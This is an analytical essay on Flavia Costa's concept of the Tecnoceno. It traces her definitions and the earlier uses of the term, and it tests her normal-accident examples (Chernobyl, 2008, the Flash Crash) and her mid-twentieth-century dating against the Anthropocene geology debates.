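# Flavia Costa's Tecnoceno: the idea of an epoch of high-energy technologies

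## Costa's definition and where the word comes from

The Argentine social scientist Flavia Costa uses the word Tecnoceno (in English, Technocene) for the present epoch in the Earth's history, which began when humanity started to change the whole planet with powerful and dangerous technologies. Her first example is nuclear energy, and she puts the beginning at around 1950. The word is a variant of "Anthropocene", the better-known name for an epoch shaped by human activity. Costa set out the idea in her 2021 book *Tecnoceno: algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida* (algorithms, biohackers and new forms of life) and has since restated it in essays and interviews.

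Costa is a researcher at CONICET, Argentina's national research council, and teaches at the University of Buenos Aires. She described how she came to the subject in an interview, *La historia del humano technités y la historia natural, biológica, cósmica* (Osorio, Aulestia Calero and Carrera, 2022, though the interview is dated January 2023). In 1994, while still a student, she became an assistant in the university's seminar on Informatics and Society. Héctor Schmucler had created the seminar because he believed technology was the great philosophical and cultural problem of the time. Costa and her colleagues there later started the magazine *Artefacto*, subtitled "thoughts on technology". When commercial internet reached Argentina in 1995, it was advertised as a passage "from the atom to the bit", and the editors answered that someone ought to study who owned and profited from the machines.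 They also devoted a dossier to Günther Anders, a philosopher of the atomic age. Costa now directs the Tecnoceno Lab, a centre for work on art, technology and society.

On 23 April 2020 Costa published an essay in the magazine *Anfibia* that described covid-19 as a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for an accident to be expected in certain complex systems. *Apuntes para que la próxima tormenta no nos sorprenda* (Vilardo, 2022) reports Costa as saying that this essay prompted *Tecnoceno*. She wrote the book's introduction and epilogue during the pandemic. Of the three chapters in between, two come from research she did from 2017 to 2019, and the third reworks part of her 2010 doctoral thesis.

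The book's introduction defines the epoch, but its chapters cover subjects that readers may not expect from the title. The first is about the extraction of data from internet users. The second is about artists who respond to genetic and biometric surveillance, and the third is about what Costa calls "infotechnological" forms of life, in which people understand the world through information systems and increasingly merge with them. The idea of a leap in scale connects these subjects to nuclear energy. Vilardo explains this leap by saying that human action now reaches up to the whole planet and down to genes, molecules and the details of behaviour. However, reach in one direction does not prove reach in the other. A company that can track the habits of a billion people has a new kind of power, but tracking them does not in itself alter the climate. Flores Campos (2023), in a review also titled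 *Tecnoceno*, complained that Costa at times loses the larger argument in long lists and many proper names, and would have welcomed a fuller philosophy of technology. The later essays are the better source for the concept itself.

### The Anthropocene and the two disputes over it

In 2000 the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen and the ecologist Eugene Stoermer published a short article proposing that the Earth had entered a new epoch, the Anthropocene. Stoermer had used the word informally since the 1980s. Crutzen used it at a conference in Mexico, also in 2000, when he lost patience with colleagues calling the present epoch the Holocene. As Costa summarises their article, industry, urban growth, intensive farming, overfishing, burning fossil fuels and chemical pollution were together changing the planet's chemistry and biology. Crutzen and Stoermer placed the start of the epoch in the early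 Industrial Revolution, with the steam engine and the turn to fossil fuels.

The ending "-cene" comes from the Greek for "new", and geologists use it in the names of epochs, such as the Holocene, which began when the last ice age ended almost twelve thousand years ago. Adding it to a name implies that the change will be visible in the rocks, which historical terms such as "atomic age" and "information age" do not imply. *The Anthropocene*, a paper that compares the geological meaning of the word with its uses in other fields, states that formal recognition requires a precisely defined unit whose lower boundary has the same age all over the world. Costa uses the ending without proposing a boundary of her own, and relies on the one that geologists working on the Anthropocene had chosen.

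The proposal relies on the concept of the Earth System, which treats the atmosphere, oceans, soils, ice and living things as one interacting whole. People have always changed their surroundings, for example by clearing forests or draining marshes, but most of those changes stayed local. Acting on the scale of the Earth System means changing how the whole works. Costa's examples include climate warming, species loss and disruption of the cycles that carry water, carbon, nitrogen and oxygen between air, land and sea. She adds that some of the resulting changes are already irreversible or about to become so.

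One of the two disputes that followed was about when the epoch began. Davis and Turpin's introduction to the essay collection *Art in the Anthropocene* (2015) sets out three main candidates: the clearing of forests for agriculture about eight thousand years ago, the steam engine, and the radioactive fallout that began in 1945. Costa follows the geologists who settled on the mid-twentieth century, although their parent body rejected the whole proposal in 2024.

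The other dispute was about who is responsible. "Anthropos" means the human being in general, and many natural scientists treated the species as the cause. Social scientists and philosophers objected that most people, for most of history, were not responsible. Costa gives the example of an inhabitant of Tierra del Fuego, who is not the one leaving the mark; certain countries are, in a certain period and with a certain way of producing things. The objection has led to what *Scientific American* calls an "astonishing variety" of substitute names, including Tecnoceno. The most widely accepted is Capitalocene, the age of capital.

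### Four versions of one definition

Costa first defines the Tecnoceno at the start of the 2021 book. *El malestar digital en la cultura* (Pugliese, 2022) quotes her definition of it as the epoch in which we set in motion technologies "of high complexity and very high risk", leaving traces in the world that expose today's populations and "future generations, of our species and of other species", over the coming millennia. Costa reworded the definition in the January 2023 interview, again in *Cinco propuestas para el Tecnoceno*, a 2024 magazine essay on research for the new epoch, and again in a longer 2025 essay, also called *Tecnoceno*.

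| Version | The technologies are | What comes of them | Technologies she names |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 book, quoted by Pugliese | of "high complexity and very high risk" | Traces that endanger later generations and other species | Nuclear energy |
| 2023 interview, Osorio and colleagues | of "very high intensity and risk" | They "build this era of the anthropos" | Nuclear testing, infocommunication technologies |
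| 2024 essay, Costa | "complex" | Humanity begins to be a "geological agent" on the scale of the Earth System | Biotechnology, nanotechnology, petrochemicals, psychiatric drugs, nuclear energy, AI |
| 2025 essay, Costa | of "high intensity and high risk" | Humanity begins to be an agent on the scale of the Earth System | Nuclear industry, petrochemicals, biotechnology, infocommunication technologies |

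("Infocommunication technologies" is Costa's term for the technologies of information and communication, from the telegraph to AI, with the cables, servers and satellites that they need.)

Costa always has in mind technologies whose effects reach the whole planet and outlast the people who started them. The defining sentence of her 2024 essay does not mention risk, but the essay ends with a passage on accidents, so she had not dropped the idea. In both essays she credits these technologies with unprecedented growth in population, lifespan, and the production of food and goods, and says that they also left lasting damage.

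Costa calls these technologies "complex" in some places and "high-intensity" in others, without saying which quality should decide what belongs in the group. Complexity concerns the parts of a system and how they affect one another, while intensity, in the 2025 essay, refers to the energies that a technology releases. A nuclear power station has both. Burning coal releases a great deal of energy with fairly simple equipment, and it has done much to warm the planet, while a laboratory that edits genes is complex but uses little energy. The choice of word therefore matters, because coal is a doubtful member of the group if the test is complexity, and the genetics laboratory is doubtful if the test is energy.

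Her list of technologies also changes. The 2024 version is the longest and includes psychiatric drugs, which have changed how people live but are an odd choice as a force acting on the oceans and the atmosphere. The 2025 definition omits psychiatric drugs and nanotechnology, and it includes AI under infocommunication technologies instead of listing it separately. Both lists end with some form of "and others", so Costa does not mean them to be complete.

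Costa's emphasis also shifts from those who will suffer the consequences, including people and animals not yet born, in 2021 to humanity as an agent in 2024 and 2025. Her defining sentence includes the word "geological" in 2024 but not in 2025. She gives no reason for dropping it, though the 2025 essay also reports the geologists' rejection of the Anthropocene. That essay reuses material from two 2024 texts, so the versions are probably best read as restatements for different readers rather than successive corrections.

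### Earlier uses of the word

"I did not invent the term", Costa told Osorio and colleagues. She traced it back to "at least" 2015, when two philosophers she names as sources used it in texts published in the same collection, edited by Davis and Turpin.

In his essay there, Peter Sloterdijk treats "Anthropocene" as a word that assigns guilt, as in a court case, and asks who is really being accused. He answers that it is European civilisation and its technical elite, who brought coal, oil and engines into use, while the rest of humanity mostly took up these technologies later. He therefore sees Crutzen's choice of a word that accuses everybody as "a gesture of Dutch politeness—or fear of conflict". He writes that it would be better to speak of a "Eurocene", or of a "Technocene" that Europeans began.

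Jean-Luc Nancy said in an interview that he hardly knew the literature on the Anthropocene, but wondered whether "Technocene" might be a more appropriate name, since human beings had existed long before the epoch in question. He immediately added that this was "not a very interesting discussion". He was more interested in how the effects of human technology had replaced natural limits, such as climate and soil, as the main conditions of life.

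These sources are slight, and Costa herself calls them two brief interventions. Sloterdijk begins his account in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, and Nancy begins with industrial development in Europe. Costa kept their term but moved the start to the atomic age, so she uses it to name something that happened within industrial civilisation rather than industrial civilisation itself.

Other authors have used the term at greater length:

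- The anthropologist Alf Hornborg put it in the title of a book chapter, *The Political Ecology of the Technocene* (2015), about "ecologically unequal exchange", the lopsided flow of labour, land, energy and materials between parts of the world economy.
- Hermínio Martins, a Portuguese sociologist born in Mozambique, used it in critical writings on the part that science and technology play in economic growth, and a book published after his death collects articles of his under that name.
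- López-Corona and Magallanes-Guijón (2020), in *It Is Not an Anthropocene; It Is Really the Technocene*, meant that technology can now alter the basic processes of the Earth System, so that scientists should study it as a dimension of that system in its own right.

Costa quotes the last of these in both her essays. Its reasoning is close to hers because it treats technology as something to analyse and act on, whereas Sloterdijk was mainly concerned with blame.

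It is less certain whether anyone wrote "Technocene" before 2015. Both philosophers' texts in the collection are translations, so the remarks must be somewhat older than the book. Hamilton and Grinevald (2015) quote a list of supposed forerunners of the Anthropocene: the Italian geologist Antonio Stoppani's "Anthropozoic", the American Joseph LeConte's "Psychozoic" of 1879, and the "noösphere" of Vladimir Vernadsky and Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, from 1926. These older names refer to humanity or to mind, and none singles out technology.

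### Mundoambiente

Costa uses her own word, *mundoambiente*, from *mundo* (world) and *ambiente* (environment), for the surroundings in which people live in this epoch. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, she says in the interview, the two seemed easy to tell apart. The environment was natural, while the world was what people had built, including their tools, culture and politics, and was the source of meaning in their lives. Nature was the background to human history. Costa holds that this division no longer works, because that background now changes with what people do and changes them in return.

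Costa also accepts an idea she takes from Aristotle, by way of the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, that human beings are technical by nature. This creates a difficulty for her definition. If human beings are technical by nature, their surroundings were always partly artificial, and a ploughed field is already a *mundoambiente*. She recognises that this history can be told as a single long development or examined for breaks. She argues that there has been a break, because human technical activity has now reached the scale of natural history, so that the two histories, in her phrase, "have met". Her argument depends on this claim about scale, since without it *mundoambiente* would describe any human settlement.

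Costa earlier used *mundoambiente* more narrowly. In a passage of the 2021 book that Pugliese quotes, it means the internet, an environment that people cannot leave because they increasingly depend on it. By 2025 it means the whole living space of the species. The two senses overlap in the physical equipment and remains that Costa often points to. The "cloud" is a set of buildings full of servers, connected by more than four hundred cables on the sea floor. A mass of manufactured rubbish, which she compares in size to Peru, drifts in the North Pacific and is part of the sea for the animals that live there.

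## High-energy technologies and the limits of foresight and control

Costa often describes the technologies of the Tecnoceno as releasing, or "unleashing", energies. "Energy" here can mean the physical quantity measured in joules or kilowatt-hours or, as in everyday speech, the power to cause large effects. A technology can have a great deal of this power while using hardly any fuel or electricity.

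Nuclear fission is high-energy in both senses. Splitting all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium-235 releases roughly three million times as much heat as burning a kilogram of coal, and some of the waste stays radioactive for many thousands of years. Petrochemicals are a mixed case. Oil and gas are concentrated fuels, and the plants that process them can explode. But plastics do lasting harm because people make so much of them and they break down so slowly, which has little to do with the energy they contain.

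Gene editing is high-energy only in the everyday sense. It is powerful because living things copy themselves, so a change to one organism can spread to its descendants without further laboratory work. In her interview with Osorio and colleagues, Costa gives the example of bacteria that biologists design to clean polluted water. She also borrows the anthropologist Paula Sibilia's comparison between tying a plant to a stake to straighten it and programming its genes so that it always grows straight.

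Digital networks use a lot of electricity. The International Energy Agency estimated that the world's data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. The news site Asianet Newsable reported in November 2026 that the agency expects this to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. That is a heavy load for some local grids, but a small share of the world's electricity. Costa's case for including these networks is based more on what they allow people to do than on how much electricity they use.

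In her 2025 essay, Costa calls these technologies both "hard", because they form part of the planet's basic infrastructure, and "soft", because they produce and circulate meaning. A submarine cable is hard in this sense, while the news and rumours it carries are soft. The hard side also includes mining. Costa told the Argentine newspaper La Voz, in *La era del tecnoceno*, that information technologies are among the main sources of demand for lithium and rare metals, whose extraction damages whole regions. The soft side can have physical results too, for instance when an online panic sets off a run on the stock market.

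Of the four technologies, only fission is clearly on Costa's list because of its physical energy. "High energy" works better as a name for the power to cause large and lasting effects. That meaning covers all four, but it also covers older inventions such as the plough, which permanently changed whole landscapes. Costa needs another criterion to separate the new technologies from older ones, and she uses the danger of losing control.

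### Inhuman powers

Costa explains the phrase "inhuman powers" in a published conversation with the Chilean researcher Jesús Santorcuato, *¿Cómo hacemos de las ruinas el hogar?* ("How do we make a home out of ruins?") (Costa and Santorcuato, 2024). She says that human beings are, for the first time, releasing energies that deserve this name, because an uncontrolled release could endanger a large part of the world's population and other species. Her main example is the nuclear industry, which needs strict safety procedures to keep its energy contained. "Inhuman" here describes the size of the force, which people set off but may be unable to stop.

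A footnote to the conversation defines the phrase differently, as power that works through autonomous technologies and algorithms beyond direct human control. Something can easily fit one meaning without fitting the other. A reactor that operators watch day and night still holds an inhuman power in Costa's sense. A program that rejects loan applications without human review fits the footnote's definition but not Costa's, because it threatens no species. Costa's own explanation is the better guide, since it matches the rest of her argument.

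Some of Costa's examples fit better than others. She lists aeronautics among the industries whose accidents can harm people not yet born. An air crash can kill hundreds of people, but it does not normally injure later generations. Aircraft do contribute to climate change, but through routine flights rather than accidents.

### Four premises

Costa does not set out her argument in numbered steps. It combines four claims, each from a different thinker:

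1. People can make things whose effects they cannot imagine (Günther Anders).
2. Every new technology brings its own kind of accident (Paul Virilio).
3. Systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have accidents (Charles Perrow).
4. The resulting dangers can be neither calculated nor controlled (Ulrich Beck).

Costa takes the epigraph of her 2021 book from Anders's writing on the atomic age. As Pugliese quotes it, Anders called modern people "inverted utopians". Ordinary utopians cannot build the world they imagine, and he thought modern people had the opposite problem of being unable to imagine the world they build. If so, good intentions are not enough, because people cannot guard against a result they have not imagined. The argument is less convincing as a general rule, since the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how far extra carbon dioxide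 would warm the Earth, long before the effect became serious.

Virilio, a French theorist of speed, held that whoever invents a technology also invents a specific accident. The train brought derailment, the aeroplane the air crash, and nuclear energy the uncontrolled release of radiation. He thus saw accidents as part of a technology's history, not interruptions to it. But his claim applies as much to bicycles as to reactors, and it cannot be used to predict how often an accident will happen or how bad it will be.

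Perrow explains how this happens with his idea of the normal accident, which he developed after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, but a light in the control room led the operators to believe that it had closed. They then inferred from their instruments that the reactor had too much cooling water, so they cut the emergency supply. Each fault was small and fairly ordinary, but together they produced a situation that the operators could not understand in time.

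Perrow's theory has two conditions. Interactive complexity means that parts of a system can affect one another in ways that its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. Tight coupling means that one step follows another so quickly, and with so little slack, that people have no time to think. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so if a course goes wrong, the staff have weeks to sort it out. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant meets both conditions. In *Hacia un salto de escala en la imaginación social*, a review of Costa's book, Rodríguez (2022) describes Costa's version in much the same terms, as processes too fast to stop and unexpected interactions outside the planned sequence.

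A "normal" accident is therefore one that arises from the way the system is built, even if it is rare. Costa goes a little further and describes such accidents as inseparable from the system's productivity. In another review, *Tecnoceno. Algoritmos, biohackers y nuevas formas de vida*, Penchansky (2023) explains that Costa considers these accidents unexpected and inevitable, but not unforeseeable. These descriptions are compatible because it is possible to know that some accident will happen without knowing which one or when. People can still reduce the risk, for example by building fewer plants or placing them far from cities.

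Costa quotes the German sociologist Beck's view that, for the first time in history, the dangers we face are "not calculable and not controllable". An insurer can estimate the limited cost of a factory fire from earlier fires, but there is no such record for a disaster that spreads across borders and lasts for generations, with no clear end.

Perrow sorted the victims of accidents by how closely they were involved: the operators of a system; its other workers and users, such as passengers; bystanders; and future generations, whom he called "fourth-party victims." Future generations have no say in the decision to run the risk and may get none of the benefit. Radiation can harm them by damaging inherited genes or poisoning land for centuries. The idea links Costa's theory of accidents to her definition of the epoch, which includes the danger to later generations.

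Beck's premise is somewhat at odds with the rest of Costa's argument. If the dangers were wholly beyond control, her call to prevent the next accidents would have little point. Her argument works better with the weaker claim that nobody can calculate or control these dangers completely. Rodríguez also notes that Costa's outlook is less catastrophic than Anders's or Virilio's, and that she ends with practical proposals.

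A larger difficulty is that much of the damage in the Tecnoceno comes from normal operations rather than accidents. A coal-fired power station warms the planet even when it works properly. Fertiliser running off fields and companies clearing forests for farmland also cause damage without any accident. The four premises help to explain Chernobyl, but they explain much less about climate change, the first item on Costa's own list of what marks the epoch.

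### Testing the cases

Costa's book links the explosion at Chernobyl, the 2008 financial crisis, the fires in the Amazon and the coronavirus pandemic. The book's blurb, which the website Margins reproduces, calls all four "normal accidents". In her 2024 magazine essay, Costa adds the Flash Crash, a sudden fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010.

Costa calls such events "general", meaning that they affect whole regions; "multiscalar", because they reach from the household to international relations; and "transversal", because no single field of expertise is enough to deal with them. These terms are useful for describing consequences, whereas Perrow's two conditions concern causes. An event can therefore meet all of Costa's criteria without being a normal accident in Perrow's sense.

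A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986 during a safety test. Engineers wanted to know whether a turbine, still spinning after they cut off its steam, could power the cooling pumps for the 35 seconds the emergency diesel generators needed to take over. The reactor was clearly tightly coupled, since it ran out of control within seconds, and the test interacted with its design in a way the operators did not understand.

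Calcines Pedreira (2021), in *Chernobyl como 'accidente postnormal'*, nevertheless denies that Chernobyl was a normal accident. He trained at the plant as a student a few months before the explosion. His first argument is that politics and secrecy distorted the official record from the start, and that experts still disagree about the sequence of events and even the number of explosions. In August 1986 the Soviet delegation in Vienna blamed the operators alone, and the advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency accepted this account. In 1992 the advisers named faults in the reactor's design as the real technical causes, though they still held the operators partly responsible.

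His second argument is that the reactor had serious weaknesses because its designers meant it to produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons. He therefore prefers the term "postnormal accident".

Doubt about the exact sequence does not rule out Perrow's explanation, since normal accidents are inherently hard to reconstruct. The point about the design is stronger. The historian Kate Brown told Sanchís (2020) that a secret Politburo document recorded 104 minor accidents at the plant before the explosion. She added that nuclear engineers knew this type of reactor had serious defects, but repairs would have cost money. If so, the disaster was partly a failure to act on a known danger, which differs from an interaction that nobody could have foreseen.

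Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks had sold one another complicated products based on home loans, and losses spread quickly when borrowers stopped paying. In a 2010 essay, *The Meltdown Was Not an Accident*, Perrow accepted that the financial system was complex and tightly coupled, his two conditions for a "normal accident". He still rejected that label for the crisis, putting the main blame on bankers and officials who knew about the risks and took them for their own benefit. Costa's theory therefore lacks the support of its main source on this point.

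The Amazon fires are the weakest case for the limits of foresight and control. People start most of them on purpose to clear land for cattle and crops, and the forest is not a technical system with designers and operators. Still, the fires can spread further than anyone intended, and the loss of forest can alter rainfall far away.

Lerman (2022), in *Teoría del accidente*, explains why Costa's readers found the idea persuasive in 2020, during the coronavirus pandemic. The world was more connected than ever, with intensive food production and complex biomedical experiments, and in systems like these a small failure can have enormous effects. Costa also points to population growth, damaged ecosystems and deep inequality. Air travel spread the virus quickly, but governments had weeks to respond, and some used them well, so the coupling was much looser than in a reactor. The origin of the virus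 is still in dispute. A laboratory escape would be a technical accident, while an infection from a wild animal would be one only in a very broad sense.

Costa writes that in the Flash Crash, an AI program reacted wrongly to an unexpected situation and a trillion dollars disappeared in nine minutes. But according to the official report, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission in September 2010, a large investor used an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The program simply kept its sales at nine per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

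High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Other firms' systems then paused or withdrew from the market, and prices collapsed. Futures prices stopped falling after the exchange automatically suspended trading for five seconds. Most shares were back to normal prices by about three o'clock, some fifteen minutes later.

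Costa is therefore wrong about the AI, and the trillion dollars was mostly a paper loss that lasted minutes. But the crash fits Perrow's theory better than any of her other examples. Several programs worked as designed but interacted in a way nobody had planned, too fast for people to follow. The five-second pause shows that designers can sometimes loosen a tightly coupled system.

### Can careful organisations prevent accidents?

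Some researchers doubt that such accidents are inevitable. In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power plant. All seemed to meet Perrow's conditions but had very few serious accidents. The researchers attributed this to constant training, spare equipment and staff, and a habit of reporting small mistakes. On an aircraft carrier, even a junior sailor can halt a landing. This approach became known as high-reliability theory.

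Perrow's supporters reply that a good record may be partly due to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a series of near-disasters in the history of US nuclear weapons, some involving the safety devices themselves. A backup is also another part that can interact with the rest of the system in unplanned ways.

Costa has proposed the safest industries as a model for AI, citing a rate of about one accident per million operations. This is compatible with her belief that accidents are inevitable, because an accident that is very unlikely in any one operation can be almost certain over many. If each operation has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident, independently of the others, the chance of at least one accident is about 63 per cent over a million operations and more than 99 per cent over five million.

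The comparison is less reassuring for AI. A service that answers a hundred million requests a day would still have about a hundred accidents a day at that rate. Whether this is acceptable depends on how much harm each accident does. Aviation also became safe partly because people investigated crashes and corrected their causes, a method that does little to prevent a disaster too large to be allowed to happen even once.

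### Accidents of AI

Costa ends her 2021 book with a call to prevent the next "normal accidents" of AI. She blames a way of designing AI that rewards unsustainable competition and deepens inequality. In her 2025 essay she asks, following Virilio, which accidents are specific to AI, and leaves the answer to future research.

Costa expects more than one type of accident. In her conversation with Santorcuato, she describes the danger of a disinformation industry that weakens democracy, and of an "accident of time", a future in which machines hold knowledge whose origin no living person can trace. She also fears that some people want automated systems to take over decisions that parliaments and newsrooms now reach by discussion.

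Only the second of these is much like an accident. People who spread disinformation usually mean to do it, and replacing a parliament with software would be a political decision. Costa's broad use of "accident" draws attention to harms that engineers might overlook, but it can also hide the people responsible. Perrow raised the same objection about the 2008 financial crisis.

Costa's practical answer is a "philosophy of the accident", the study of technologies through the risks and failures they can produce. One aim is to open up systems that companies and governments keep closed, so that the public can debate them. She also wants developers to test AI systems before release and monitor them in use, because the law tends to apply only after harm has occurred.

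Her Dutch example involves two cases that are easy to confuse. SyRI was a government system that combined personal data from different agencies to find possible benefit fraud. A court in The Hague stopped its use in February 2020 because the system violated the right to private life. In the childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, partly with the help of a separate risk-scoring model. The government resigned over this in January 2021. The wrongful accusations went on for years, though officials could have stopped them in that time. Tight coupling does not explain that delay, but monitoring with the power to intervene might have shortened it.

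European law now provides for some monitoring of this kind. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has a non-binding guide to monitoring AI systems after they go on the market, the *Guía vigilancia poscomercialización*. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Costa discussed it in 2023, is now law, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Even then, monitoring will work best for harms that somebody has thought to look for, and Anders's premise is a reason to expect unforeseen ones too.

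## Why the epoch is dated to the mid-twentieth century

Costa takes the Tecnoceno's starting date of around 1950 from Earth System scientists and geologists. Her main examples of accidents are all from 1986 or later, so they cannot explain that starting point. It is based on three different dates, which people often confuse.

The earliest date is 1945. On 16 July the United States exploded the first atomic bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test code-named Trinity, and in August it bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The second date is about 1950, when many measures of human activity began to climb much faster than before. The third is 1952, when the United States first tested a large thermonuclear (hydrogen) bomb. Fallout from the 1945 bombs had been mostly local, but thermonuclear explosions were much bigger and threw radioactive dust into the stratosphere, where winds spread it over the whole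 planet.

Costa uses the middle date. Her 2025 essay describes the new stage as "at least 70 years" old and gives the geologists' starting point as around 1950, as she had in the 2023 interview. The essay also names the Atomic Age as the beginning, which would normally mean 1945. The two dates rest on different evidence, though a few years hardly matter on a geological scale.

### The Great Acceleration

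The evidence for 1950 comes from 24 graphs published in 2004 by a team led by the chemist Will Steffen. The graphs covered 1750 to 2000, and *The trajectory of the Anthropocene* (Steffen, Broadgate and colleagues, 2015) extended them to 2010. Twelve show human activity, including population, energy use and the number of large dams. The other twelve show changes in the Earth System, including carbon dioxide in the air, ocean acidity and the loss of tropical forest.

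The team chose 1750 as its starting date to include the Industrial Revolution, where Crutzen had placed the beginning of the Anthropocene. It expected human influence to grow from then on, but did not expect the sharp change that appeared around 1950. Historians such as John McNeill already knew about this change, but most Earth System scientists did not. It was named the Great Acceleration at a conference in 2005.

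World population grew from roughly 0.8 billion in 1750 to 2.5 billion in 1950 and 6.9 billion in 2010. Atmospheric carbon dioxide rose from about 277 parts per million in 1750 to 311 in 1950 and about 389 in 2010. On average, it rose nearly eight times as fast after 1950 as in the two centuries before.

Costa overstated the pattern when she told Santorcuato that all the indicators rise drastically from 1950. Steffen and colleagues acknowledge that the mid-century bend is not equally clear in all the Earth System graphs. The spread of farmland and other domesticated land slowed from about 1950, and telephone subscriptions began to rise sharply only around 1990. Some of the graphs cannot show whether there was a bend in 1950 because their data start too late. The figures for international tourism and sea fishing begin in 1950, those for paper in 1961 and those for motor vehicles in 1963.

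The longer series, such as carbon dioxide and population, are better evidence. The team also chose 1950 because they found clear signs that people had pushed the Earth System outside its normal Holocene range only after the middle of the century. Coal and steam had left a worldwide trace before that, but there was only weak evidence that they had changed how the whole system worked. This supports Costa's date well, since she too defines the epoch by human action on the scale of the Earth System.

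### From Trinity to Crawford Lake

To define an epoch, geologists need a physical marker in geological layers as well as a change in a trend. In 2009 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, which covers the last 2.6 million years, set up the Anthropocene Working Group to look for one. The subcommission reports to the International Commission on Stratigraphy, which is part of the International Union of Geological Sciences.

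Twenty-six of the group's members proposed early on, in *When did the Anthropocene begin?* (Zalasiewicz, Waters and colleagues, 2015), that the epoch should start at the moment of the Trinity explosion, just before half past five in the morning, local time. They thought a calendar date would be simpler than a layer of sediment because records of the period were so exact. They acknowledged that the radioactive signal became prominent worldwide only some years later, and offered 1950 and 1954 as alternatives.

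The group later decided to look for a physical layer after all. In a vote announced in May 2019, its members agreed by 29 to 4 that the Anthropocene should be a formal unit with a reference point in the ground, and by the same margin that its main marker should come from the mid-twentieth century. These votes decided only what the group would propose to its parent bodies.

In July 2023 the group announced that it had chosen Crawford Lake in Ontario, Canada. The mud on the lake bed forms a separate layer each year, so researchers can count the layers like tree rings. According to the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy's *Working Group on the ‘Anthropocene’*, the proposed epoch would begin with the 1952 layer, where plutonium rises sharply. The group also chose supporting sites in Japan, China and Poland.

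The subcommission rejected the proposal by twelve votes to four, with three abstentions, in a vote held between 1 February and 4 March 2024. The commission and the union upheld the result later that month.

The union's statement on the vote, *The Anthropocene*, lists the main objections. People had altered their surroundings long before 1950, through early farming, the colonisation of the Americas and the Industrial Revolution. Their effects also began at different times in different places, so no single date fits them all. The new epoch would be shorter than one human lifetime, on a scale whose units last thousands or millions of years. Jan Piotrowski, a member of the subcommission, told The New York Times that the proposal "narrows down the whole importance of the Anthropocene". Some geologists would rather call the Anthropocene an "event", like the build-up of oxygen in the air more than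 two billion years ago, which has no formal boundary.

The subcommission's chair, Jan Zalasiewicz, and a vice-chair, Martin Head, who both belonged to the working group, objected that the discussion had been too short and had left out some of the evidence. The Vienna Anthropocene Network's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision* reports that the working group also complained of procedural irregularities and a lack of scientific counter-arguments. The union replied that the organisers had already extended the discussion by a month, and that geologists had known the details of the proposal for years. The present epoch is still officially the Holocene, and in March 2026 the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy still had the rejection at the top of its web page on the subject and described the group as a "former" working group.

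### Three corrections to Costa's account

Costa misattributes two of the votes on the Anthropocene. She told Osorio and colleagues that the International Commission on Stratigraphy had voted for it in 2019, but only the working group had, and her version makes it sound as if the profession had accepted the epoch. She corrects this in her 2025 essay but attributes the 2024 vote to the commission instead of the subcommission.

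Costa writes that the radioactive traces came from tests of "civil" nuclear energy, but they came from the more than five hundred nuclear weapons that governments exploded in the open air. The first nuclear power station to supply a public grid, at Obninsk in the Soviet Union, opened in 1954, two years after the Crawford Lake layer formed.

The third mistake is Costa's claim, in her conversation with Santorcuato, that caesium-137 and americium-241 will stay in the sediments for hundreds of thousands of years. Caesium-137 loses half its atoms about every thirty years, so only a thousandth of it will remain after three centuries. Americium-241 lasts longer but will almost disappear within several thousand years. The durable marker is plutonium-239, which has a half-life of about 24,000 years and which geologists should be able to detect for some 100,000 years.

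### Did the marker cause the change?

Costa's step from the marker to the name is a more serious problem. In the 2023 interview, she says that geologists found caesium from nuclear tests and dated the Anthropocene to around 1950, and that the epoch is therefore really a Tecnoceno. She told Santorcuato that the release of very intense and risky energies made possible the enormous growth after 1950.

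However, a geological marker does not have to be a cause. Geologists want a signal that is sharp and widespread, and Zalasiewicz and colleagues say that how easily layers can be matched can matter more than historical importance. Their example is the boundary between the Ordovician and Silurian periods, over 440 million years ago. A severe ice age had led to a mass extinction, but geologists placed the boundary where two species of graptolite, a small sea animal, first appear in the rock at a site in Scotland. The graptolites were a convenient sign of roughly when the extinction happened, though they did not cause it.

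Sometimes the marker does come from the cause. The iridium-rich dust at the end of the age of the dinosaurs came from the meteorite that caused the extinction. The question for Costa is whether plutonium is more like the iridium or more like the graptolites, which mark a boundary but did not cause it.

The energy figures suggest that the nuclear tests mark the start of the epoch without having caused it, as graptolite fossils do for some older periods. All the atmospheric tests together released the equivalent of roughly 440 million tonnes of TNT, or a little under two exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). In 1960 the world got about that much energy from fossil fuels every week. Zalasiewicz, Head and colleagues (2023), in *Un planeta transformado*, put the energy now obtained from fossil fuels at about 500 exajoules a year. At that rate, it takes less than two days for fossil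 fuels to release as much energy as all the tests.

Nuclear power stations cannot have started the Great Acceleration, because they supplied none of the world's energy in 1950, and they have contributed only modestly to it since. Their share peaked at about 6 per cent around 2000 and has been about 4 per cent in recent years. Fossil fuels supplied roughly 70 per cent of the total in 1950, if firewood and other traditional fuels are included in that total, and have supplied a little over three-quarters for most of the period since the 1970s.

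Even fossil fuels do most of their harm through the greenhouse gases they leave behind, rather than the energy they release. Zalasiewicz and colleagues estimate that greenhouse gases cause the Earth to retain about 15 zettajoules of extra heat a year, some thirty times the energy that people get from burning the fuels. The gases would be just as harmful if nobody had used that energy. Costa's picture of humanity "unleashing" dangerous energies therefore fits bombs much better than it fits fossil fuels.

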